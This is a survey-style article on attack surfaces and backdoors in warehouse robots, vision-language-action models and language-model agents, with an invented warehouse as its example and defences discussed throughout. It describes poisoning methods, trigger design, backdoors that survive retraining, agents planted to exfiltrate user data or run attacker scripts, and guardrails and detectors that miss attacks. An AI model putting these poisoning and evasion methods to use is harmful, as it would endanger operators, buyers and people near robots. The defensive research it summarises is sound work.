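Misleading signs and adversarial patches are easy to confuse because both appear in front of a camera, but they cause different failures. An adversarial patch causes a perception error, such as mistaking a person for a box. When a system reads a misleading sign correctly and obeys it, the error is treating the sign as a source of instructions, which better vision would not fix.

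False state can be harder to spot than a false instruction because it contains nothing that looks like a command. It can also be mistaken for an ordinary error. Hansen and Xu report that in Google's tests, ER 2 was 57.4% accurate at judging which fifth of a task a video frame came from. An operator who sees such a planner misreport progress has little reason to suspect an attack.

The decision layer contains internal reasoning, plans and goals, and the commands, code and tool calls that turn a plan into movement. An attack belongs to this layer only if the attacker acts on one of these directly, for instance by editing the list of skills the planner can call. A label on a box counts as text in the scene, even if it leads to a bad plan. Some VLAs never produce a written plan, so their commands may be the first thing an outside monitor can check.

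The infrastructure layer covers networks, passwords, cloud services, the software that passes messages between a robot's parts, and messages from other robots. Hansen and Xu describe robots of different makes handing work to each other under ER 2, so a false message from one machine could become an input to the next.

The last layer, physical execution, contains motor commands, trajectories and the stop function. An attacker might want a robot to freeze at a busy moment, which can cost a warehouse as much as a wrong movement.

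Liu and colleagues also supply twelve yes-or-no questions, one for each surface, and tell analysts to stop at the first direct point of attack. This works in most cases, but the questions do not always follow the order of events. Suppose an intruder steals a password to the warehouse's memory store and uses it to write false notes there. The question about memory comes third and the one about passwords tenth, so an analyst could stop at memory and never record the stolen password, even though the theft came first. It is safer to write down all the steps in order and then use the questions to name each one.

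### Why a mechanism is not a place of entry

Security teams often sort threats by technique, using names like "backdoor" and "prompt injection", but they can't tell from these names where to put a check.

The cue that triggers a backdoor may be a word, an object in view or a particular position of the robot's joints. If the attacker planted the behaviour in the training data, Liu and colleagues record the supply chain as the entry point, even when the cue arrives through the camera. A warehouse that bought better cameras would still have the backdoor.

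The entry point varies even more with prompt injection. The same sentence could reach the planner from a box label, a note in the memory store, a web page or another robot, and different people control each of these sources. A filter that looks for hostile wording may miss the sentence in every case, because its wording can be harmless. For example, a sign that tells forklift drivers to turn left is useful information about the building, but it should not change where the robot is going. The planner therefore needs a rule about which sources may change the task.

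### A simpler map for dividing responsibility

Twelve surfaces are a lot for a meeting with a supplier. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use four layers instead. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey.) They began with 290 candidate papers and kept 96, filing each one where the risk or remedy first comes in:

- the foundation model itself, including its weights and training;
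- the robot, from its sensors to its motors;
- the supporting ecosystem, which includes cloud services, memory, outside tools and suppliers;
- governance, which covers accountability, regulation and harm to the public.

The two schemes share a principle but group some attacks differently. Gong and colleagues place a poisoned VLA in the model layer and a tampered robot-software package in the ecosystem layer, whereas Liu and colleagues classify both as supply-chain attacks. Liu and colleagues also separate misleading signs from adversarial patches, which Gong and colleagues group together as visual manipulation of the model.

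The four layers are better for drawing up a contract because they roughly match the companies involved. They also cover privacy and who is responsible for an accident. The twelve surfaces suit the engineers who decide what to test, since a sign and a patch need different tests. Li and colleagues divide attacks into those during training and those during use, which is even quicker to apply. With that division, the warehouse can at least decide whether to start with the vendor's records or its own building.

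Whichever scheme a company chooses, it should give vendor updates their own entry. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three AI threat-modelling methods on a small firm's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. All three methods identified poisoning, and two identified prompt injection. None identified supply-chain threats or excessive agency, where a model has permission to do more than its job requires. Although the study covered only one system, these gaps are a good reason to add both threats by hand. The seven staff members surveyed, who had read about the results but not applied the methods themselves, asked for templates, short training sessions and clear ownership.

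### Who can reach what in the warehouse

The table below applies this to the invented warehouse. Liu and colleagues add two levels of access to white-box and black-box. A grey-box attacker knows part of the design, and a system-level attacker can reach networks, passwords or messages between robots. Physical closeness is separate from access, because someone with a full copy of the weights may never get into the building, while a delivery driver walks in every day.

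| Input | Who can reach it | Access needed | Likely aim | Who is responsible for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and VLA updates | Vendor's staff, contractors who record demonstrations, intruders in the update channel | Ability to change data, weights or update files | Plant the same hidden behaviour in every robot | Vendor tests and signs each release; automation manager accepts or refuses it |
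| Supervisors' requests | Supervisors, or anyone using their logins | Black-box | Get a robot to do a forbidden job | Operations manager |
| Memory store | IT staff, vendor's support engineers, anyone whose text the planner saves | A login, or just text that ends up in a note | Repeat a wrong action on later shifts | IT manager |
| Labels, signs and screens | Suppliers, drivers, visitors, customers returning goods | A printer and a parcel | Divert goods | Integrator that configures the planner |
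| Cameras and other sensors | People on the floor, intruders on the camera network | Closeness; for a computed patch, often a copy of a similar model | Make a robot misjudge an object or stop | Robot maker, then the site's safety engineer |
| Stock records and status reports | Stock-system users, suppliers that submit delivery data | An account | Cause a wrong action from a correct request | Stock-system manager |
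| Planner connection and outside tools | Cloud provider, network intruders, owners of pages the planner reads | System-level, or control of a page | Replace plans, copy site data or cut off service | IT security manager, with the provider |
| Messages between robots | Anyone who controls one robot | System-level | Spread a fault through the group | Integrator |
| Skill list, motor control and stop function | Maintenance staff, network intruders | Physical or system-level | Cause dangerous movement or freeze the robots | Site's safety engineer |

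The table has no rows for internal reasoning and plans because nobody outside the system supplies them directly. They belong in the description of an attack's path instead. Each check has a named owner at the warehouse or one of its suppliers, but the warehouse still needs to see the evidence. A vendor's promise to test its updates gives little assurance unless someone at the warehouse reads the results.

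The table also helps set priorities. Thousands of people could send the warehouse a parcel, and a label costs almost nothing, but each label affects only the robots that see it. Far fewer people could tamper with an update, but one success would reach all ten robots and every other customer of the vendor. The memory store combines easy access with a lasting effect. Nagaraja and colleagues note that injected text in stored memory can reappear each time the system retrieves it, long after the attack.

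If the cloud service uses outside tools to look something up while writing a plan, the lookup happens on the provider's computers. In Nagaraja and colleagues' design, the on-site server had no record that the planner had consulted outside material. The warehouse should ask the provider for a log of such lookups, or turn them off if it doesn't need them.

Logs also help investigators find the cause of an accident. No part of that design kept signed, tamper-evident records, so investigators could not have told whether a dangerous movement came from the operator, the planner, a sensor or the network. Gong and colleagues find the same weakness across the field, where robots often lack unified records of where components came from, when models changed and what happened during operation. A model provider, a robot maker, an integrator and a warehouse are all involved, and each could plausibly blame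 another, so the contract should specify who keeps which records and for how long.

### Where the research is thick and thin

Liu and colleagues counted how often each surface appears in 58 attack records and 61 defence records, collected up to 15 August 2026. Most records cover several surfaces, so the columns add up to far more than 58 and 61.

| Layer | Surface | Attack records | Defence records |
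|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| Incoming information | User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Incoming information | Context and memory | 2 | 2 |
| Incoming information | Text and signs in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Incoming information | Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Incoming information | World state | 4 | 8 |
| Decision | Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
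| Decision | Plans and goals | 17 | 22 |
| Decision | Commands, code and tools | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure | Networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | Other robots and agents | 4 | 4 |
| Execution | Motor control and stopping | 5 | 18 |

Half the attack records involve cameras and other sensors, and half involve commands. All 29 records that involve commands also list at least one other surface, such as the user's instructions or the training data, so these attacks often start elsewhere and end up at the commands.

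Defences cluster even more heavily around commands, with 46 of the 61 records. A check at that point, such as a runtime guard, can stop a dangerous movement whatever caused it. But as Gong and colleagues point out, blocking a movement does not remove a poisoned model or repair a compromised service, so the same fault can return in the next task. The figure of 46 probably also overstates the protection against attackers, because researchers built some of these defences to catch ordinary faults, such as failed manipulation.

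The corpus has the least research on memory, networks and outside services, and communication between robots. The warehouse depends on all three, and its managers are less likely to find published tests for them and may have to pay for their own. The corpus covers only robots and closely related systems, so the count of two for memory does not mean researchers have ignored memory in agents that operate computers.

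Liu and colleagues warn against reading the counts as levels of risk, and call them "a map of academic attention". Researchers study attacks through cameras and commands partly because these are easy to measure on standard benchmarks. More than half the attack records date from 2026, so the pattern could change quickly. Gong and colleagues likewise found slower growth in work on the supporting ecosystem, but this only weakly confirms the pattern, because Liu and colleagues used that survey as a main source of papers. For the warehouse, the number of people who can send it a parcel is a better guide to the risk from labels than the number of papers on label attacks.

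## Checking demonstrations and robot policies for planted behaviour

Buyers of a VLA rarely see the recordings it learned from. In the warehouse example, a contractor, someone at the vendor or an intruder in the update channel could have planted a backdoor. (The warehouse's planner is a language model, so poisoned web text is a risk there too.)

Suppose a contractor records 1,000 demonstrations of a robot taking boxes to dock 1. In 50 poisoned recordings, a certain object stands on a nearby shelf and the robot goes to dock 2 instead. A policy trained on these recordings can lower its loss by learning to go to dock 2 when the object is present. Training can't distinguish this pattern from a legitimate one, such as slowing down near people. To trigger this behaviour, the attacker then needs someone to put the object on a shelf in the warehouse.

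### Why ordinary tests pass

The attacker wants the robot to misbehave when the trigger is present and to work normally the rest of the time. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, write these aims as two quantities that the attacker tries to make as small as possible:

Attack success: the average over observations o of L_adv(π⁺(δ(o)))

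Attack stealth: the average over observations o of |V_π⁺(o) − V_π(o)|

Here π⁺ is the poisoned policy, and π is a clean policy trained for the same task. δ(o) is the observation with the trigger added. L_adv measures how far the poisoned policy's action is from the one the attacker wants, and V is the expected return from that point on. If both quantities are zero, the robot does what the attacker wants whenever the trigger appears and otherwise scores as well as it would with the clean policy.

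An acceptance test measures how well the robot performs in ordinary scenes, and the attacker has taken care to preserve that performance. If the trigger is an object that appears by chance in one scene in 10,000, a test of 300 runs has only about a 3% chance of including it. The result is valid for scenes like those tested, but it does not cover an attacker who chooses when the object appears.

Even if the trigger appeared during a test, the failure might look like an ordinary fault. In *BadVLA* (2025), a study of backdoors in VLAs, the arm began triggered runs normally, then drifted off course and missed its grasp. Testers who saw this once in 300 runs would probably blame the camera or the gripper.

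### Ways to poison a policy

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded experience, including rewards. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed in *BAFFLE* that someone who can change only the dataset can plant a backdoor in the policy. To identify bad actions, they used the data to train a policy that earned as little reward as possible. They then added false records that combined the trigger with a bad action and a high reward. All nine learning algorithms they tested were vulnerable, and showing the trigger for 5% of an episode cut returns by about half or more.

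Behavioural cloning ignores rewards, but an attacker can still poison it without falsifying any actions. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) added a small patch to some of the frames in which the expert driver accelerated in a simulated driving game, and left the recorded actions unchanged. The policy learned to accelerate whenever the patch appeared. A reviewer who compared each action with the road ahead would have found nothing wrong, because every action was correct.

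Kalra and colleagues also found that the damage depends heavily on when the trigger appears. Showing it 100 times at random moments lowered the average score from 833 to 795. Showing it up to 100 times at moments when the policy strongly favoured a different action, such as turning, lowered the score to −4,732. A tester who finds a suspicious pattern and tries it at random moments could therefore wrongly conclude that it is almost harmless.

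The attacker in *BadVLA* controls the whole training process, as a company that trains models for hire might. The attacker first trains the vision part of the model to react to a trigger object, then trains the rest on clean data to restore normal performance. Simply mixing poisoned examples into the training data produced models that failed every task even without the trigger, so any acceptance test would have caught them.

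Later studies found that a contractor with access only to the data posed more of a threat to a VLA than that result suggested. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) put physical objects into the demonstrations and got VLAs to pursue the attacker's goal when those objects were in view. *AttackVLA* (2025) planted a whole sequence of movements.

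*ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) explains why simple poisoning fails. A clean image and a triggered one look almost the same but call for very different actions, so training on them pushes the model's weights in opposite directions, and the clean examples usually have the stronger effect. The team altered the poisoned images to reduce this conflict. With 5% of the data poisoned, the model carried out the attacker's chosen action in more than 80% of simulated trials. *BadVLA* reached 13.1% in one set of tasks when it could change only the data.

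The trigger does not have to be visible to the robot's cameras. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the arm's starting joint positions as the trigger. Their attacker can alter the fine-tuning data but knows nothing about the model, and later sets the arm's starting pose, as a maintenance technician could. They tested five models on five tasks with a cheap real arm. Each task had 100 recordings, so poisoning 10% of the data meant altering only about ten per task.

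| Study | What the attacker controls | Share of data altered | With the trigger | Without the trigger | Real robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong, Yang and colleagues | Recorded experience | 10% | Returns fell by 47% to 65% | Returns fell by 3.4% on average | No |
| Kalra and colleagues | Images in demonstrations | 2.3% | Policy accelerated 96% of the time, against 31% for a clean one | Score of 839, against 841 | No |
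| *BadVLA*, main tests | The whole training process | Not a data-only attack | 0% to 5% of tasks succeeded | 93% to 100% succeeded, against 95% to 98% for the original model | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Fine-tuning data and starting pose | 10% | 89.5% to 98.3% of tasks failed | Success fell by at most 3.7 percentage points | Yes |

Guo and colleagues counted any failed task as a success for the attacker, including some that would have failed anyway. The weakest of their five models failed 15% to 20% of the time before poisoning. Their results show that an attacker can reliably stop a robot from doing its job, which is easier than making it do something specific.

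Guo and colleagues also tested *BadVLA*'s visual triggers on the real arm, where the triggers caused failure in 54% to 76% of trials. They attribute the triggers' unreliability to changes in lighting and viewpoint, which don't affect joint readings. In simulation, visual triggers and starting poses worked about equally well. High success rates for visual triggers in simulation may therefore overstate the danger in a real building, though this comparison comes from a team promoting a rival method.

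### Safe recordings, unsafe synthetic data

Developers can use a world model to turn a small set of recordings into a much larger synthetic set. Rathbun and colleagues found that attackers can exploit this. In their scenario, a company sells recordings of robot demonstrations after slightly altering the video frames. The recordings look safe, and a customer who trained directly on them would get a safe and capable robot. The harm appears only when the customer feeds them into a world model and trains on the output, so inspecting the recordings on delivery would not reveal any dangerous behaviour.

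The attacker needs white-box access to the world model, which is a strong assumption but a reasonable one for many customers. Training one leading model, Cosmos-Predict 2.5, took 4,096 high-end graphics processors, so most robot developers will probably use a public model that the attacker can also download.

Rathbun and colleagues carried out the whole attack on a reinforcement-learning policy trained in a world model instead of a simulator. They altered the starting images so that, when the trigger was in view, the world model's predictions broke down unless the policy took the attacker's chosen action. The policy could then make progress only by taking that action, so it learned to take it whenever it saw the trigger.

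The team altered 5% of the starting states in a simple navigation task, repeated the training with five random seeds, and tested the policies in the original simulator. The poisoned policies did as well as clean ones without the trigger, but when it was present they kept moving in the attacker's chosen direction until they reached a corner. This shows that altered images can produce a backdoored policy, although only in a small simulation. r2Dreamer, a world model with a different design, was much harder to attack. The team had to change their method and alter 25% of the starting states.

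The team has only a proof of concept for VLAs. The world model in these tests turns a few frames and a written request into a video of the task, and a second model produces the motor commands. The attack was meant to make the world model generate a video of a dangerous action instead of the safe one requested, such as putting a knife on a plate that is going into the microwave. The team tried nine dangerous objects, generated 20 videos per object in each setting, and checked the results by eye. The table gives the share of videos that showed the dangerous action, averaged over the nine objects.

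| Camera position | Vague request | Specific request | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Slightly different | 42% | 26% | 1% |

The attack's success rate varied widely between objects, which the averages don't show. With the unfamiliar camera position and vague requests, the attack worked every time with a gun but only 5% of the time with a bottle of oil. A customer can reduce the risk by writing more specific requests, but the seller chooses the camera position and the objects in the scene.

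Nobody trained a VLA on these videos. Some showed objects appearing from nowhere or the gripper holding things in impossible ways, and the second model could not infer accurate commands for the new scenes. The tools' poor quality therefore offers some protection for now, but probably not for long, since developers are trying to improve them. Many failed attacks still spoiled the video, so a customer could end up with a robot that performs worse, even if it isn't dangerous.

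### Signatures and records of origin

A digital signature lets a customer confirm that a file came from the vendor and has not changed since the vendor signed it. The signature should cover the weights, the training data and the file of statistics that converts action tokens into movements. It does not show whether the contents were clean when signed, because the vendor may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned demonstrations.

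Records of origin help vendors check demonstrations. The large public collection described by Li and colleagues covers 22 kinds of robot and has many contributors, so a single signature on the whole collection would reveal little about any one of them. A useful record would include who made each demonstration, which robot they used, and any later editing. The record would not expose a dishonest contributor, but once someone identified one, the vendor could use it to find that contributor's recordings and every model trained on them.

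Weights can also change after delivery. *FlipVLA* (2026) showed that changing a limited number of bits in a VLA's parameters can plant a backdoor triggered by an object, with no retraining and little effect on normal performance. A customer who checks the signature only on delivery would miss this. The robot's software should check the weights each time it loads them, and few people should be able to write to the computer that stores them. This check would still miss a change made in memory while the robot is running.

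### Inspecting synthetic data

Because a world model can turn safe recordings into dangerous ones, someone has to inspect its output as well. Rathbun and colleagues found that two automatic checks were poor at detecting dangerous output. The guardrail supplied with Cosmos-Predict 2.5 did not block direct requests to pick up a handgun, and it missed the attacks too. The team thinks the guardrail was designed to stop nonsensical videos, not dangerous ones.

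They also had a vision-language model label 90 videos, all of which showed the robot picking up the dangerous object. It was right about two-thirds of the time, but in only one of ten videos with a fork. Some of these errors probably occurred because, in many successful attacks, the dangerous object turned into the requested one partway through the video. For example, a knife became a block of cheese as the arm picked it up. The video then seems to show the robot doing what the user asked, but the same movements in the real kitchen would pick up the knife.

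Reviewers therefore need to compare the video with the original scene and ask which real object the arm would touch. This takes a person's time, which offsets some of the money saved by using synthetic data. A developer could have people check a random sample, along with every video in which an object changes or appears from nowhere. The random sample will catch an attack that affects a large share of the videos, but could easily miss one that affects a few.

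### Detecting unusual behaviour

A developer can also look for signs of a backdoor while the robot is working. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that learns from runs without a trigger. One part learns what the VLA's input tokens normally look like, and another learns how they normally change from one layer of the network to the next. If either measure moves too far from normal, the detector raises an alarm. Using the detector requires access to the model's internal values, so a customer who rents the model over the internet would need the vendor's help.

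The researchers trained the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on others. It caught every triggered run of *BadVLA*, 83% of those with Zhou and colleagues' attack, and 74% of those with a third attack that makes the gripper open at the wrong moment. Two of the ten rival detectors also caught every *BadVLA* run, but they caught only 15% and 18% of the runs with Zhou and colleagues' attack. That attack makes the robot move smoothly towards the wrong goal, which looks much like a normal robot doing an unfamiliar task.

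False alarms could still make the detector impractical. In the tests with Zhou and colleagues' attack, it raised an alarm in 8.6% of harmless runs. If the warehouse's robots did 1,000 jobs a day and the trigger appeared in one job in 10,000, staff would see one real alarm about every 12 days, along with roughly 1,000 false ones, and would soon stop paying attention. The false alarm rate was much lower in the tests with the other two attacks (0.6% and zero), so a buyer should measure it on its own tasks.

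The detector also works best after an earlier incident. The part that tracks changes between layers contributed most to detection on unfamiliar tasks, but the researchers chose which layers to watch after the detector had flagged a triggered run on a familiar task. For the gripper attack, the other part caught only 15% of triggered runs on its own. An alarm may also come too late. With the gripper attack, it came on average between five and six model calls after the trigger appeared, by which time the robot could have dropped what it was holding.

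On a real robot arm, the detector caught every run with Zhou and colleagues' attack and raised no false alarms, but the test covered only two tasks with 30 runs each. Even 60 harmless runs without a false alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 5%. A much simpler detector did just as well in this test.

In a November study, *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) weakened several common detectors, although some checks on the robot's behaviour still worked.

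### Retraining on clean data

Most customers will fine-tune a VLA on their own demonstrations anyway, and this sometimes helps against backdoors, but the results vary widely. When Gong, Yang and colleagues retrained their poisoned policies on clean data, performance with the trigger present improved by at most 8%.

Two studies disagree about how well the *BadVLA* backdoor survives retraining. *BadVLA* reports that the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on average after retraining on other tasks. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) found that the attack's success rate fell to 31.7% in one simulated benchmark and 36.6% on real robots, which is still a serious problem. The difference presumably comes from how each team did the retraining, so a customer can't assume that its own retraining will have the same effect as either.

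*Inject Once Survive Later* also presents an attack designed to survive this treatment by planting the backdoor in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. After retraining on clean data, the backdoor still worked 95.3% of the time in the same simulation and 79.8% of the time on real robots. The backdoored model succeeded on 95.0% of normal tasks, against 96.4% for a clean model, so a customer would have little reason to suspect anything.

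Retraining works much better once someone has found the trigger. *TMT* trained poisoned models to take the same action with the trigger in view as without it. Success on triggered tasks rose from less than 1% to between 92% and 96%, while normal performance changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. These results are preliminary. The method needs matching scenes with and without the trigger, so it can only repair a backdoor the developer already knows about.

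Less demanding treatments did little to stop the attacks. Compressing the camera images or adding noise to them left *BadVLA*'s average success rate above 94%. Guo and colleagues' attack still worked 86% of the time after heavy compression, as expected, since its trigger is not in the image. Removing some of the model's neurons did not stop this attack either.

### Varying the objects and the starting pose

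Testers can look for triggers directly by changing what is in the scene. It is best to run each job twice, with and without an object, and compare the robot's movements as well as whether it finished. This can reveal a change in behaviour that an overall success rate would hide. The tests should include the moments when a wrong movement would do the most damage, because Kalra and colleagues' results suggest that a trigger may do little at other times.

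Testers cannot try every possible trigger. The triggers in *FlowHijack* (2026) include ordinary details such as a potted plant in the background or a watch on someone's wrist. Testers have to guess which objects to try unless the vendor shares its training data. With the data, they can start with objects that appear in only a few recordings, or that often appear alongside an unusual movement.

Starting poses are no easier to cover, because an arm with six joints has a million of them even if testers try only ten positions for each joint. Guo and colleagues kept their trigger close to the normal pose so that nobody would notice it, which gives testers a smaller area to search. But many test teams return the arm to exactly the same position before every run, so they would never find the trigger.

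It may be easier to stop an attacker from using the starting pose. A simple program outside the model could move the arm to a fixed position before each job and prevent the job from starting if the joint readings were wrong. This would block Guo and colleagues' attack, as long as the technician who services the robot cannot change that position.

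## Checking language-model agents for planted behaviour

A robot's backdoor usually responds to an object or a pose. In a language-model agent, such as the warehouse's planner, the trigger can be any text that reaches the model, and the planted behaviour can be any command the agent can run. Attackers also have more opportunities to plant a backdoor. They can post text on the web that ends up in the training data, tamper with the recorded tasks that teach the model to use tools, or publish a base model with the backdoor already inside. After delivery, they can still reach the agent through its add-ons and memory.

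### The first attacks on agents

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) planted backdoors in three open models that ran shell commands, browsed websites and shopped online. The attacker could type the trigger or leave it where the agent would find it, for example on a product page. The agents took the harmful action in at least 85% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. After retraining on clean data, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time. However, these results came from poisoning half the fine-tuning data. With 20% poisoned, the attack on one model succeeded in either 35% or 100% of shell tasks, depending on the fine-tuning method.

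*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents BALD, a set of attacks on language models that plan for cars and home robots. A planted word made all three driving models choose the wrong action every time. A planted scene, such as a certain object at the roadside, needs no access to the running system but was less reliable, working in 36% to 100% of driving tests, depending on the model and dataset. It also set off the behaviour in 2% to 42% of similar but harmless scenes, which gives testers a chance to notice it.

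Deleting the ten most unusual words from each input cut the word attack's success rate from 100% to 24%. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 74% to 64%, took almost eight times as long, and hardly affected the scene attack.

### Poisoned web text

Both of these attackers controlled the fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can only add documents to the web text that a developer collects. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that writes terminal commands, using only clean data: example answers, human preferences about safety, and rewards for completing shell tasks. The planted command would download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite that script at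 any time without changing the model.

The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to put where the agent will read it. The other was a file path containing a certain company's name, which that company's staff and machines would supply during normal work. The table gives averages over three training runs. In the columns for 32 tries, a prompt counts if at least one of the 32 answers contained the harmful command.

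| Model size | Natural trigger, 32 tries | Natural trigger, one try | Rare trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Normal testing would not have revealed the planted behaviour. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On a test of ordinary shell requests, the finished poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones and never produced the harmful command.

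The poison worked best as ordinary-looking documents, such as technical notes, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Mock conversations showing the agent giving the harmful answer achieved only 3.2% with the natural trigger in the 4B model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can overwrite a learned way of replying but does not correct a false claim the model has learned. The documents are also harder to filter out than mock conversations because they have no distinctive format to detect.

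The backdoor also became more visible during fine-tuning on clean examples, which taught the model the format in which agents receive requests. With the natural trigger, the backdoor's average success rate in the 4B model rose from 30.2% straight after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning. In one run, the rate before fine-tuning was only 1.3%. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore have missed the backdoor.

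### How much poison, and how many tries

The amounts of text are easy to work out:

0.1% of 100 billion tokens = 100 million tokens

0.0005% of 100 billion tokens = 500,000 tokens

The smaller amount was 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each. One person with a language model could produce that much text, although the experiment assumes the text gets past the developer's filters. With this amount, the 4B agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single tries. This was the smallest amount at which the attack worked, but the result comes from one training run with the rare trigger. Twenty times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so chance clearly affects these figures. With the natural trigger, the team tried only one smaller amount in the 4B model, 250 documents, and the attack never worked. These results don't show that 2,500 documents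 are enough for a success rate of 92.7%.

Using 32 tries also raises the headline figure. Hu and colleagues justify it by noting that an agent in use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a company running thousands of jobs, but the one-try figure of 50.9%, which is still alarming, is the right measure of the risk in a single job.

The rare trigger shows why the two measures need separate reporting. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be

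1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%.

The observed figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered in a small share of the prompts, while about nine in ten prompts never produced the command. A tester looking for such a backdoor would learn more from trying many different tasks than from repeating a few.

Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks rather than the triggers. The prompts with the natural trigger were requests to set up software, where downloading a script is plausible. The team deliberately excluded download and installation requests from the prompts with the rare trigger.

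### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

The attack succeeded more often on larger models with both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. They may be right, but three models of up to 4 billion parameters aren't enough evidence to tell. All three were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. Commercial models are trained on much more text, and poisoning 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens would take 10 billion poisoned tokens, which is a lot for an attacker to get past the filters.

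A fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of a larger corpus. In the team's additional runs, 50,000 documents with the rare trigger gave a success rate of 20.8% in a 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in a 4B model trained on 100 billion. These were single runs, and results varied widely between runs, so they don't prove that larger models are safer. Earlier work that the team cites found that about the same number of documents was enough to plant simpler behaviour, whatever the size of the corpus. Many developers now finish pretraining with a stage of higher-quality text, and nobody knows how this affects the poison.

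Attacks on fine-tuning don't follow a simple trend either. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Some attacks that had worked on earlier models lost their effect on newer ones. One attack that other researchers had reported as nearly perfect in larger models failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Buyers should assume that a frontier model could carry such a backdoor, but they have no good estimate of how likely that is.

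The warehouse can't inspect the text used to train a planner it rents, so it has to question the supplier. Useful questions include where the pretraining text came from, how the supplier screened it, which outside models and recorded tasks went into the agent, and whether anyone tested the finished agent for planted commands. The answers can expose a careless supplier but not poison that the supplier missed, and a filter would have to catch almost all of the poison to be of much use.

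### Poisoned records of earlier tasks

Developers often teach a model to act as an agent by fine-tuning it on traces, which are step-by-step records of completed tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways an attacker could compromise this supply chain. Their agents used tools to handle customer service requests or carried out tasks on websites, and the planted behaviour was to send the user's private information to an outside server.

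In the simplest case, the attacker sells or publishes poisoned traces. When 5% of the traces were poisoned, a 7B customer service agent leaked data in 99.7% of tasks that contained the trigger, and a 3B agent did so in 47%.

The attacker can also poison the environment where the developer collects traces, so even traces the developer recorded itself may be poisoned. Many developers have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks, then train a smaller model on the records. In this attack, hidden instructions on a web page or in a tool's output caused the teacher to leak data, and the smaller model learned to do the same when the trigger appeared. The attack succeeded in 100% of customer service tasks with 5% of the traces poisoned, and in 91.7% of web tasks with 2.3% poisoned.

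In the third case, the attacker publishes a base model that already has the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned such models on thousands of clean examples, but the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on customer-service tasks and nearly always on web tasks. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on trusted data therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor, and it still matters where the model came from.

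The team stresses that the poisoned agents did better on normal tasks than the original models, so a buyer might prefer them. This is true but a little misleading, because any fine-tuning on relevant traces helps. The 7B customer service model completed 22.6% of tasks before fine-tuning, 41.7% after fine-tuning on clean data, and 35.4% with 5% poisoned data. With a margin of error of several points, a buyer who never saw the clean version would have no reason to be suspicious.

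When two widely used guardrail models screened the traces, they flagged poisoned web traces about as often as clean ones and caught none of the directly poisoned customer service traces. Sending data to a server is often legitimate, so a filter that examines one step at a time has little evidence that a step is malicious.

A better filter would compare each action with the task. If the user asked for a change of address, it would reject a trace that also sends the customer's details somewhere else. It could also remove any trace that contacts an outside address not on a permitted list. As with robot demonstrations, each trace needs a record of its origin, here including the websites and tools involved. These measures would probably have caught the leaks in this study, but they would not catch an attack that misuses a permitted tool in a plausible way, such as choosing the attacker's product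 in an ordinary shop. They also don't help with a backdoor already in the base model.

For downloaded models, Boisvert and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for unusual patterns inside the network. It caught every attack but raised false alarms on 97% of harmless customer service tasks and on all harmless web tasks. The team had calibrated it on data that differed from the agent's actual work.

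### Skills from a marketplace

A skill is a package of instructions, and often code, that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. Poisoned skills are already a practical problem. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign that spread them through ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent system. By 5 February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers needed one file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill, and nobody verified their identities.

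It is hard to say how common malicious skills are. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 in a snapshot of 98,380, or about one in 630, and the platforms removed all of them after the researchers reported them. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 on ClawHub, but the team did not have time to check every skill its scanner flagged. These counts are minimums, and a few prolific attackers account for much of the total.

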